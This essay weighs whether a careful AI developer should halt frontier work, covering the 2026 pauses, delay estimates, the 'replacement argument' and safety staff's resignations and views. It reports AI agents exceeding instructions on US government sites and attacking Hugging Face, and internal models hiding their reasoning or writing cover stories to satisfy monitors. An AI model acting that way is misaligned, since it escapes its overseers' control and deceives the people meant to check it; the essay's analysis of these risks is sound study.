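Replacing all the American companies at once would take longer, perhaps much longer than the present lag suggests. Chinese developers learn partly from American models through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation significantly harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. If he is right, a Chinese company that is seven months behind when it has American models to copy could need far more than seven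 months to make the same progress without them.

Within the United States, a company's closure could instead speed up its rivals. If Anthropic closed, its customers would need another supplier and its researchers would need other jobs. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 showed how quickly a company's staff can prepare to move together. Rivals would have one fewer competitor to learn from, but they would gain much of the revenue and many of the researchers that had made Anthropic fast.

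President Trump and Amodei draw opposite conclusions from the American lead over China. In September 2026 Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Amodei thinks the lead is big enough for American companies to take reasonable precautions. Amodei's argument is stronger, because a lead makes a pause less risky. But a lead of 6 to 12 months only allows a pause of about that length. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years.

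### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop parts of their work in 2026, which gives the replacement argument a small test.

| When | Company | What it stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Development of its models | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup |
| August | OpenAI | Internal work that didn't yet meet new security rules | Astra's possible Critical ability in cybersecurity |
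| September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard for security and alignment |

OpenAI announced the September pause within hours of disclosing the incidents that prompted it. According to Condon, agents collecting information from federal websites had found developer keys for the Department of Education's data, although they gathered only public information. Others had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

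No rival took OpenAI's place. The pauses may have hurt it in some way, but it kept its position at the frontier. By the middle of November it was in the top two on both Artificial Analysis's index and GDPx.

Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing frontier capabilities to projects such as alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

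Parekh, citing Reuters, writes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. This suggests that investors didn't expect a rival to overtake Anthropic for good, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

They might also have thought the delay was a formality. One commenter on the forum post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now move on to their later training, as it would have done anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, since outsiders can't see the company's training schedule. Another commenter replied that faking a public pause would be egregious, and that someone inside would probably expose it. The transfer of more than 100 people is also hard to explain as part of a normal cycle.

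### What a six-week delay changes

Lifland reports that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The AI Futures Project estimates such effects with a model of how AI development speeds up as AI does more of the research. The project compares when AI would reach certain abilities with and without the delay, and reports the median because the possible results vary widely. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day estimate is slightly too low.

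A six-week delay in pretraining can set Anthropic back by only a few days because the rest of its research continues. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model would make its researchers 6% more productive than its current best model. Working with the old model for another 42 days would then lose them about two and a half days of progress (0.06 × 42). They can also use what they learn during the delay when pretraining starts.

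Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.) Larsen and Dean estimate the effect of a much stronger measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027.

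| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
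| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year until an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

A wait that applies to every new model does more than a single delay, and each wait holds back more progress as models get better at research. But research continues during the wait with a model that is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from far more powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days if all research stopped each time, so the actual delay would be shorter. Häggström had earlier compared the danger to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and now thinks Amodei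 is offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model, so they aren't independent. If AI speeds up research less than the model assumes, every figure in the table could be wrong. The project also wants a much longer slowdown than any company has offered. But even if the figures are wrong, a company that delays one training run and continues the rest of its research has not stopped.

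Counting days also leaves out most of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. If the company makes the model's weights much harder to steal before it trains a more dangerous model, that could be worth far more than a few days.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are a few months apart. He is right in calendar time, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But if the AI Futures Project's estimate is about right, Anthropic's rivals gain only a few days on it during the pause. Losing so little ground is unlikely to get a company replaced. Companies could therefore take several more such pauses, and the pauses so far are weak evidence of what would happen to a company that really stopped.

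### Who would the replacement be?

If Anthropic stopped, the new leader would most likely be OpenAI or Google, and neither is obviously reckless by industry standards. Both had grades close to Anthropic's in the AI Safety Index, and the developers with lower grades, such as xAI and Meta, are further behind in the race.

The leaders of rival companies have also moved closer to Anthropic's position. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Altman and Musk quickly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, backed it more cautiously. On the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable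 superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Statements like these are easy to make, and OpenAI's record includes the nine-day test of GPT-4o and the computing power its safety team never received. Its July and September pauses followed incidents that its own agents had caused. It is reasonable to think OpenAI is somewhat less careful than Anthropic, but the evidence for a large gap is weak, and the replacement argument holds only if the gap is fairly large.

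A rival might even become more careful if Anthropic left the race. In the Armstrong model, the leader can take more safety precautions when the next team is further behind. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have one fewer close competitor and might take more time over each model, provided Google and the others didn't take Anthropic's place straight away.

A less careful replacement is more likely if several careful companies stop together and the rest do not. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all closed their frontier projects, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers would be next in line to replace them. People usually claim that the replacement would be less careful when one company considers stopping alone, but that is where the claim is weakest. It is much stronger as a warning about agreements that leave some developers out.

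### The race to the top

Amodei thinks a careful company at the frontier can improve the whole industry, and he calls this a race to the top. He means that Anthropic shows responsible practices are possible, and competition then pushes other companies to adopt them. He rejects the reading that it is a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes and may copy the practices that attract good staff, and the public can oversee the industry better when a developer explains its risks in detail.

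Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice. Whenever one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This probably does happen, because researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But Amodei is the only witness, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates mention a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters. (For safety, a useful false impression may be as good as a true one, and Mowshowitz accepts that the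 effects are usually good.)

The need to recruit researchers also has only a limited effect on rivals. A rival will publish a better safety report if that helps it hire ten good researchers, but it won't hold back a model for six months to do so. This fits what companies have copied from one another, which is mostly reports, tests and narrow filters.

Embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access similar to an employee's, may become a more valuable example. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from the same month, then called for similar steps across the industry. It is unclear how much Anthropic influenced this, since that summer's incidents had given the government its own reasons to want inspectors.

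Being at the frontier also helps with research, if Amodei is right that developers can learn much more about alignment from today's models than from those of 2023. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a stronger version of this idea among the objections to slowing down. If safety work is most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, the best plan may be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the work. The plan depends on stopping at the right moment. A company that gets close and carries on has helped to create the danger without stopping to do the safety work that was supposed to justify getting close.

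In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, makes a distinction that helps separate these benefits: progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky it is, and the ability to hold development back when necessary. Being at the frontier clearly helps a company with the first two. It helps with restraint only if the company uses its position to slow down or to persuade others to, and meanwhile the company's own models push development forward.

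### The cost of being ahead

Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and drawing others into both. Anyone who agrees with him that even Anthropic's safety practices are woefully inadequate will think the first race doesn't make up for the second. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic could therefore stop trying to be first but stay close enough to the frontier to do useful research and attract good people, an option the replacement argument usually ignores.

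No one has measured how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. The effect depends partly on how replaceable it is, since its presence adds little speed if other companies would fill its place completely and immediately. But if it does accelerate the field, other developers would take longer to build equally powerful AI without it. Defenders of the argument can't assume that Anthropic has a big influence on its rivals' safety practices and almost none on their speed, because both effects work through rivals watching what Anthropic does and trying to match it.

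### Zarkesh's letter

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published in November 2026, gives the most detailed insider's criticism of the replacement argument. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research, later led a team that built research infrastructure, and resigned in the late summer of 2026, partly from doubt that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

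The letter begins by accepting that Anthropic's founders were sincere. If you believe your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead. Compromises on safety then become easier to justify, because falling behind would leave the technology to people you trust less. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how good the reasons had to be before Anthropic would risk its position.

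Zarkesh thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic wasn't sure it should do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh also lists safety policies that Anthropic compromised under competitive pressure, including the promise to pause. In another case, Anthropic decided to end an arrangement under which it keeps none of a business customer's data, then reversed the decision.

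In this account, Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely on the grounds that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. The better it thinks of OpenAI, the harder it is to defend its own speed, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh noticed the same incentive in individuals. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and believing the worst of competitors helps them avoid the question.

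On balance, Zarkesh finds it hard to justify Anthropic's effect on the world. The company pushed the frontier itself, helped Chinese developers through distillation, and put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Its hawkish views of competitors and of China also made cooperation harder. Zarkesh points to OpenAI's decision to publish how well its models predict text, normally one of a developer's most closely guarded secrets, as an act of good faith that Anthropic may struggle to recognise. (Zarkesh accepts that OpenAI might have chosen that measure because it suits OpenAI.)

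This is a good argument for checking the belief that rivals are worse, but a convenient belief can still be true. Amodei and other founders worked with Altman for years, so they have evidence outsiders lack, but they also have a motive to read it unfavourably. Zarkesh's claims about acceleration are one person's judgment, with no estimate of how much faster the race became.

Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for admitting outside evaluators, delaying the next pretraining run and moving researchers to safety work. A company that treated staying ahead as its highest duty might have done none of this. Zarkesh's account can still fit these decisions if none of them seriously threatened Anthropic's position, and the estimate of two to three days suggests the delay did not. A better test of the account would be a decision that left Anthropic clearly behind for a year.

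Other critics disagree about how far to trust Anthropic. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. His view seems closer to the evidence. It makes the premise that Anthropic stays careful partly true, so the argument depends on how careful the company is.

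### Putting numbers on the argument

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p1 if a careful company leads when AI becomes decisive, and p2 if a less careful company does. If the careful company stops, a less careful one leads and the risk is p2. If it continues, it has a chance q of being the leader, but its presence adds a to the risk by speeding everyone up. The total is then q × p1 + (1 − q) × p2 + a. Continuing lowers the risk only if:

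q(p2 − p1) > a

Suppose a careful company has a 40% chance of leading the race if it continues, and the risk is 20% if it leads and 30% if a less careful company does. If the careful company stops, the risk is 30%. If it continues, the risk is 26% before counting any acceleration of the race that it causes. If that acceleration adds five percentage points, the total rises to 31% and the company should have stopped, even though it is more careful and has a good chance of leading.

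The next table shows how the gain changes when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change | Gain before acceleration |
|---|---|
| None | 4 points |
| Rivals are more careful than expected (p2 = 0.25) | 2 points |
| The careful company cuts corners to keep up (p1 = 0.25) | 2 points |
| The careful company is less likely to lead (q = 0.2) | 2 points |
| Its example makes rivals safer while it competes (their risk falls from 0.30 to 0.27) | 5.8 points |

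The last row represents the race to the top. It matters a lot because the company's example helps in the 60% of cases where a rival leads. With acceleration at five points, continuing reduces the risk only in this row, and by less than one point. Two people could agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions if one believes in a strong race to the top and the other thinks it is mostly talk.

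Falling back to second place might be better than either stopping or leading. Suppose it cuts the company's chance of leading at the decisive moment to 0.25 and weakens its example, so that rivals' risk falls only to 0.28. Suppose it also reduces the risk added by acceleration from five points to one. The gain before acceleration is then four points and the net gain is three, compared with 0.8 for a company that races at full speed. Different numbers would favour leading, but falling back is worth considering.

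Roger Dearnaley's comment on StanislavKrym's post gives a simpler calculation. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when a careful company builds AI quickly, and only a 60% chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet for the careful company. This assumes that the company will certainly lead if it continues, and it ignores how much its continuing would accelerate the race. If the company has only a 40% chance of leading, the gain from continuing falls from 20 percentage points to eight. That is still considerable, but it would disappear if the extra competition added eight points to the risk.

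The formula leaves out any benefit of stopping. A leading company that closed its frontier project and explained why might push governments to act or make it easier for rivals to slow down. If that reduced the risk by two points, continuing would have to reduce it by at least two points more than the formula requires to be worthwhile. Stopping could also achieve nothing beyond brief press coverage, and the company would have given up its influence.

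No one knows these numbers well enough to settle the question. But people who defend the argument usually focus on the difference between p1 and p2. That difference matters little if the company probably won't lead, while the acceleration the company causes matters whether it leads or not.

### Does competition weed out careful companies?

A separate claim is that competition selects against cautious companies, so the leaders will eventually be those that spent least on caution. This could happen even if every company kept its standards. Suppose a careful company and a careless one start with the same revenue, and each year the careful company's revenue triples while the careless one's grows 3.5-fold. After five years, the careless company's revenue is more than twice as large.

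Long-run selection is easy to confuse with the replacement argument because both end with a less careful company in front. The replacement argument gives a careful company a reason to continue now, while long-run selection casts doubt on whether continuing will work, because the company will either fall behind or become more like its rivals. Anyone who believes strongly in selection should therefore lower q or raise p1 in the formula, and either change weakens the case for continuing.

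Competition selects for less careful companies only if caution slows a company's growth overall, and so far the evidence that it does is poor. Anthropic started years after DeepMind and OpenAI, pitched itself as the more careful company and is now one of the two leaders. Caution may have helped it win staff and customers. Amodei's "race to the top" is in effect the claim that competition can select for responsible companies. But there are only a handful of frontier developers and a few years of history, so one success can't settle whether he is right.

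The evidence that companies adapt to competition is stronger than the evidence that competition eliminates the careful ones. Anthropic, for example, stayed near the top of the field and rewrote its promise to pause. Selection may also happen among people before it happens among companies. Researchers who reject the replacement argument tend not to join a frontier developer, or they leave, as Zarkesh did, so the people who remain are more likely to believe it. Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic, so departures alone can't have changed the company much, but nobody has counted the people who never applied.

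The answer also depends on how soon AI reaches a decisive level of capability. If that takes only a few years, small differences in growth will have little time to change who leads. If it takes decades, those differences could matter more than anything one careful company does today, unless rules that bind every developer remove the advantage of being careless.

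## What do safety staff say about the choice they face?

Many safety staff say they want the whole industry to slow down, doubt that their own company would achieve much by stopping alone, and fear that carrying on makes a catastrophe more likely. Some have said so after resigning, and a few while keeping their jobs. It is hard to tell how many of their colleagues agree. More than 1,100 people signed the best-known statement on the subject, but they asked for less than a slowdown.

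### The statement of July 2026

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (July 28, 2026) want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They think the world lacks these tools, which include rules as well as technology. They worry that automated research could accelerate AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, so companies and governments may need a way to gain time. They say every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

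Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the staff are not calling for a pause now. Someone who hopes a slowdown will never be necessary could sign their request with a clear conscience.

The number of signatures grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,171, and Nolan put it above 1,300 in September. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety at Google. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining about its safety culture, signed as an Anthropic employee. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement, so their staff risked very little by signing. The signatures are good evidence that people at every level see the race as a shared problem, but they don't show that employees disagree with their managers.

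Seventy-six of the signatories added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would provide much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared that safety work would fall behind and that international competition would leave very little margin for error. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge would be useful in itself in an assurance game.

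### Three people who left

Staff can give up more by resigning than by signing a statement. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on September 8, he gave up shares that would have become his two months later, according to *Scoop* (2026), Axios' interview with him. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, so money doesn't explain much of what he wrote.

Coxon was not a safety researcher. He had spent three years on pretraining, which is capabilities research, and he thinks people carry on for different reasons at the two companies. At OpenAI, Coxon wrote, many "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic they understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly. If he is right, the typical Anthropic researcher feels the conflict much more sharply than the typical OpenAI researcher. (Gao and Carroll show that some people at OpenAI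 feel it too.)

Coxon's own fear grew gradually. Huxiu summarises a *New York Magazine* feature from October in which he and seven other former employees of the leading developers explained why they had left. He recalled that the job at first felt much like any other mathematical research. By the end, he was looking at what the company expected from its next model and thinking that this one, or the one after it, might really frighten him.

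Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He joined Anthropic in May, three months after it dropped its promise to pause, and stayed for four months. His accusation is therefore mostly a prediction: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that Anthropic's staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh made a similar complaint in a letter two months later.

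Josh Engels and Joe Benton both worked on safety and left for METR within a few weeks of each other. Engels, who had been on Google DeepMind's safety team, told reporters, "There are no adults in the room". According to Yicai, he had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%. He had enjoyed the job, but IT之家 reports that the summer's incidents made him more worried. He was alarmed less by any single incident than by what they suggested about the reliability of increasingly independent systems. At METR he planned to study how training produces misalignment and whether existing safeguards are good enough. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai, another DeepMind safety researcher, left at about the same time.

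Benton used to lead an Anthropic team that studied how people could supervise AI more intelligent than themselves. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says many safety researchers he knows feel that their companies are stuck in a race. They feel that if they stop, "less conscientious people" will replace them, and if they carry on, they may share responsibility for enormous harm. He writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified by what they are building. He also thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

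Benton's proposal is fairly moderate. He thinks holding progress at today's pace, instead of the much faster pace the companies want, "could be a win". He doubts governments will find the will to do even that while outsiders can't see what happens at the frontier, so he chose an organisation that inspects it.

Benton heard directly from his colleagues, so his account is the best single piece of evidence that safety staff feel trapped. He and Engels have a mild conflict of interest, because METR's work is more valuable if companies need watching. But they took on that conflict when they changed jobs, and they probably didn't choose METR over a frontier developer for the money.

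Other departures had little to do with the race, so counting every well-known resignation as a protest against it would give too high a number. Some of the people in the *New York Magazine* feature objected to military work, and others thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a failed campaign to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

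### Two people who stayed

People had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon did. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable exits or mass statements over safety since 2023, including his. This time, though, senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he had written.

Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon "is correct" about how seriously people at Anthropic take the danger. Hubinger, who estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to a plan for aligning superintelligence, Curi and colleagues report. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, vouches for his sincerity and points out that Hubinger was working on these problems long before there was money in language models.

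Samuel Marks, who signed the July statement, went further than its wording. He wrote that many employees of AI developers "desperately want to slow down" so that they can work out how to build AI more safely, and he described this as the intent of the statement. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

Marks also said that, "insofar as there is a plan" for aligning future systems, developers hope to make AIs good enough at alignment research to align their successors better than people can align today's models. He stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety work will make an extinction-level outcome less likely.

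Hubinger and Marks had more to lose than an anonymous source, and it would have been easier for them to contradict Coxon or keep quiet. But they are two safety researchers at one company, and their posts are as much evidence of what Anthropic tolerates as of what its staff believe. Marks's "many" is an impression, though Marks is well placed to form one. People at other companies may find it harder to speak, particularly at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers in October.

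### The debate over unreleased models

By late autumn, the debate inside the companies had shifted to whether some models should exist at all. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Mills also reported that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests.

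Part of the problem is that researchers are losing one of their main ways of supervising models. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of rule-breaking. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the monitor. One researcher expected that models more intelligent than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current methods would then stop working.

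Staff disagreed about what to do. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the Axios report, lists the options:

- keep future frontier models for internal use only
- sell narrower products that give outsiders limited access to them
- stop training more powerful models

Internal use would protect the public from criminals using a powerful model, but it would do little about the race. The company could still use the model to build the next one, and the model could still escape from a test. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Secrecy would also worsen the problem that bothers Benton, because even fewer outsiders would know how advanced the technology was. A company that did this alone would give up revenue while its rivals continued to sell their best models.

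OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that the debate was happening.

Some sources also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and employees at several companies said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These complaints are hard to reconcile with Marks's remark about seniority and Coxon's claim that he heard executives express fear in private. Both accounts may be right, since a chief executive can fear extinction in general and still underestimate what a testing team saw last week. The sources may also have had different executives in mind, but nobody can check that without knowing who they are.

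Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and their account fits earlier reporting. In August, a source described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). But some of Mills's sources worked outside the two companies, and satisfied employees have less reason to talk to a reporter. The report is strong evidence of a serious debate, though only weak evidence of which side most people took.

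### What makes it a trap

An employee feels trapped by believing three things at once: that a slowdown by everyone would be much safer, that a slowdown by one company would change little, and that carrying on adds to the danger. If the employee lacks even one of these beliefs, the conflict mostly disappears. Someone who thought one company could make a difference by stopping could campaign for that at work, and someone who thought the work was harmless could carry on with it.

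In an assurance game, a company whose rival is moving fast does better by racing too, although both companies would prefer to hold back together. An employee can accept this reasoning and still be horrified by it.

Many staff think the work is dangerous, and Marks, Gao and Benton all describe a wish for the industry to slow down. The belief that stopping alone would achieve little has the least direct support of the three. Gao wrote that nobody is *willing* to stop alone, and the July statement describes pressure not to, but neither is a claim that stopping alone would be useless. Only Benton and Coxon clearly attribute that view to their colleagues, and both were talking mainly about Anthropic.

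### The company's choice and the employee's

Benton's description combines a company's choice about whether to stop with an employee's. If a company stops, the world loses a frontier project, and rivals might make up for it within months. An employee who leaves is usually replaced. The employee has far less power over the race but more freedom, since a researcher can move to METR or criticise the industry in public without giving up a business worth a trillion dollars.

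The effect of leaving also depends on the kind of work a person does. Losing a capabilities researcher may slightly delay the next model, whereas losing a safety researcher may mean the model is released on the same day with less testing. A safety researcher who worries about adding to the danger must therefore have a more indirect effect in mind, such as making a risky model good enough to sell or giving the company a reputation for care that it doesn't deserve.

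Whether an employee thinks the company should stop doesn't determine whether the employee should leave. Someone who wants Anthropic to stop can still do safety work there until it does, and someone who thinks it should continue can leave because their work would be more useful elsewhere. O'Callahan (2025), a Google engineer who was very worried about AI, decided to stay for the time being because his own work was far from improving its capabilities, but said he had to keep re-examining the decision.

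### Staff who don't feel trapped

Some of Mills's sources believed that developers could work out how to control their most advanced models. Anthropic took a similar position in August 2026, when it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which was slowing down the release of Astra at the time. An employee who trusts the safeguards has no reason to feel torn, but that trust is harder to defend if models hide their reasoning, because safeguards depend partly on being able to see what a model is doing.

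Others think that faster progress makes AI safer. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better, although their failures can be more serious. Yicai describes a related argument, that stronger AI helps researchers build better safety tools. The plan Marks outlines depends on a similar assumption.

Better average behaviour isn't enough to support the argument. If a new model goes wrong half as often but does five times as much damage when it does, the expected harm is two and a half times as great. Engels also disputes the premise, because he thinks recent models have been getting less aligned. His evidence isn't conclusive, since some of the worst behaviour came from tests designed to provoke it. Better measurements could narrow this disagreement, since it is about facts.

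A few people seem to think a company should stop even if its rivals don't, though it is hard to find a current employee who has argued this publicly. Some of Mills's sources wanted the companies to stop training new models, but she doesn't report whether they would want one company to stop alone. Coxon urged researchers not to treat "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down. But he was hopeful about agreements between American companies, so he may not have been arguing that a company should stop alone.

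The argument for stopping alone is better than most discussions of the race suggest. Suppose three developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of their next model. The chance that at least one does is about 14%. If one company stops, that chance falls to just under 10%. It would return to 14% only if the risk at each of the other two rose by about half, to 7.4%.

The argument for stopping alone works if every powerful model is a separate source of danger, and the summer's incidents, which involved models from several developers, give that idea some support. The argument is much weaker if most of the danger comes from whichever company reaches a decisive capability first, because one company's exit would then mainly change which company that is. Staff who disagree about stopping alone may be disagreeing about which of these dangers is larger.

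Finally, some employees may not think much about catastrophe. O'Callahan asked colleagues whether Google would follow OpenAI in offering erotic chat, and some said they would quit if it did. He found it interesting that this was a firmer limit for them than the threat to human existence. The anecdote involves only a few people at one company, but it fits Coxon's description of OpenAI.

### What does the typical employee think?

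It is hard to find any survey that asks staff at frontier companies about slowing down. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, but it asked how they use AI tools at work. AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers in 2022, and Nolan reports that the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question specified losing control of AI. Most machine learning researchers don't work for a frontier developer, and those who believe there is a danger don't necessarily want their employer to stop.

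We can't tell from the signatures what share of staff agree with the statement without a reliable count of the people who could have signed. If 3,000 employees seriously considered it, the 1,171 signatures would be 39% of them. If 10,000 did, they would be 12%. People who didn't sign may have thought the statement too weak or too strong, or may never have seen it. The total also includes executives and other employees as well as safety researchers.

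Resignations have the opposite problem, because they draw attention to people who found staying intolerable, while worried researchers who stay seldom make the news. Safety researchers also join AI developers. One left METR for OpenAI to measure how close recursive self-improvement is, believing that the work would go better there.

An anonymous poll could separate views that the present evidence mixes together. It would need questions on whether employees want all developers to slow down, whether they would still want their own company to slow down if its rivals didn't, and for how long. It should report results for safety and capabilities staff separately, because Coxon's account suggests that answers could differ a great deal even between two neighbouring companies in San Francisco.

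## Should a worried employee stay or leave?

A safety researcher with rare skills can often do more good by staying, provided the company acts on what they find. An engineer who makes models more capable usually has a better case for leaving or switching to safety work, although one departure hardly slows a company down. Both decisions depend heavily on who would take over the job, a question philosophers were already arguing about in the 1970s.

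### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children. George can't find work, and the strain at home is harming the children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder than George would.

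A consequentialist judges actions only by their results. On the facts Williams gives, a consequentialist would say that George should obviously take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams doubts that this is the right answer. He thinks it leaves out the idea that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If George took the job, he would be acting against one of the commitments that make him who he is, and so would lose what Williams calls integrity.

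The usual reply is that George would be keeping his conscience clear while other people suffered the consequences. Williams answers that this persuades only someone who already sees George's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against a salary. George is reluctant because he thinks the work is wrong.

Among AI staff, pretraining engineers most closely resemble George, because their work directly produces the thing they fear. A safety researcher could share George's commitment and honour it by staying, since their job is to find the dangers. Integrity gives the researcher a reason to leave only if they think helping the company at all is wrong, or if the safety work has become a way to get risky models released.

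### "If I don't, someone else will"

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover takes the consequentialist side but thinks people accept the excuse in his title far too easily. He separates the claim that my contribution is too small to matter from the claim that someone else will make it if I don't. People often confuse the two.

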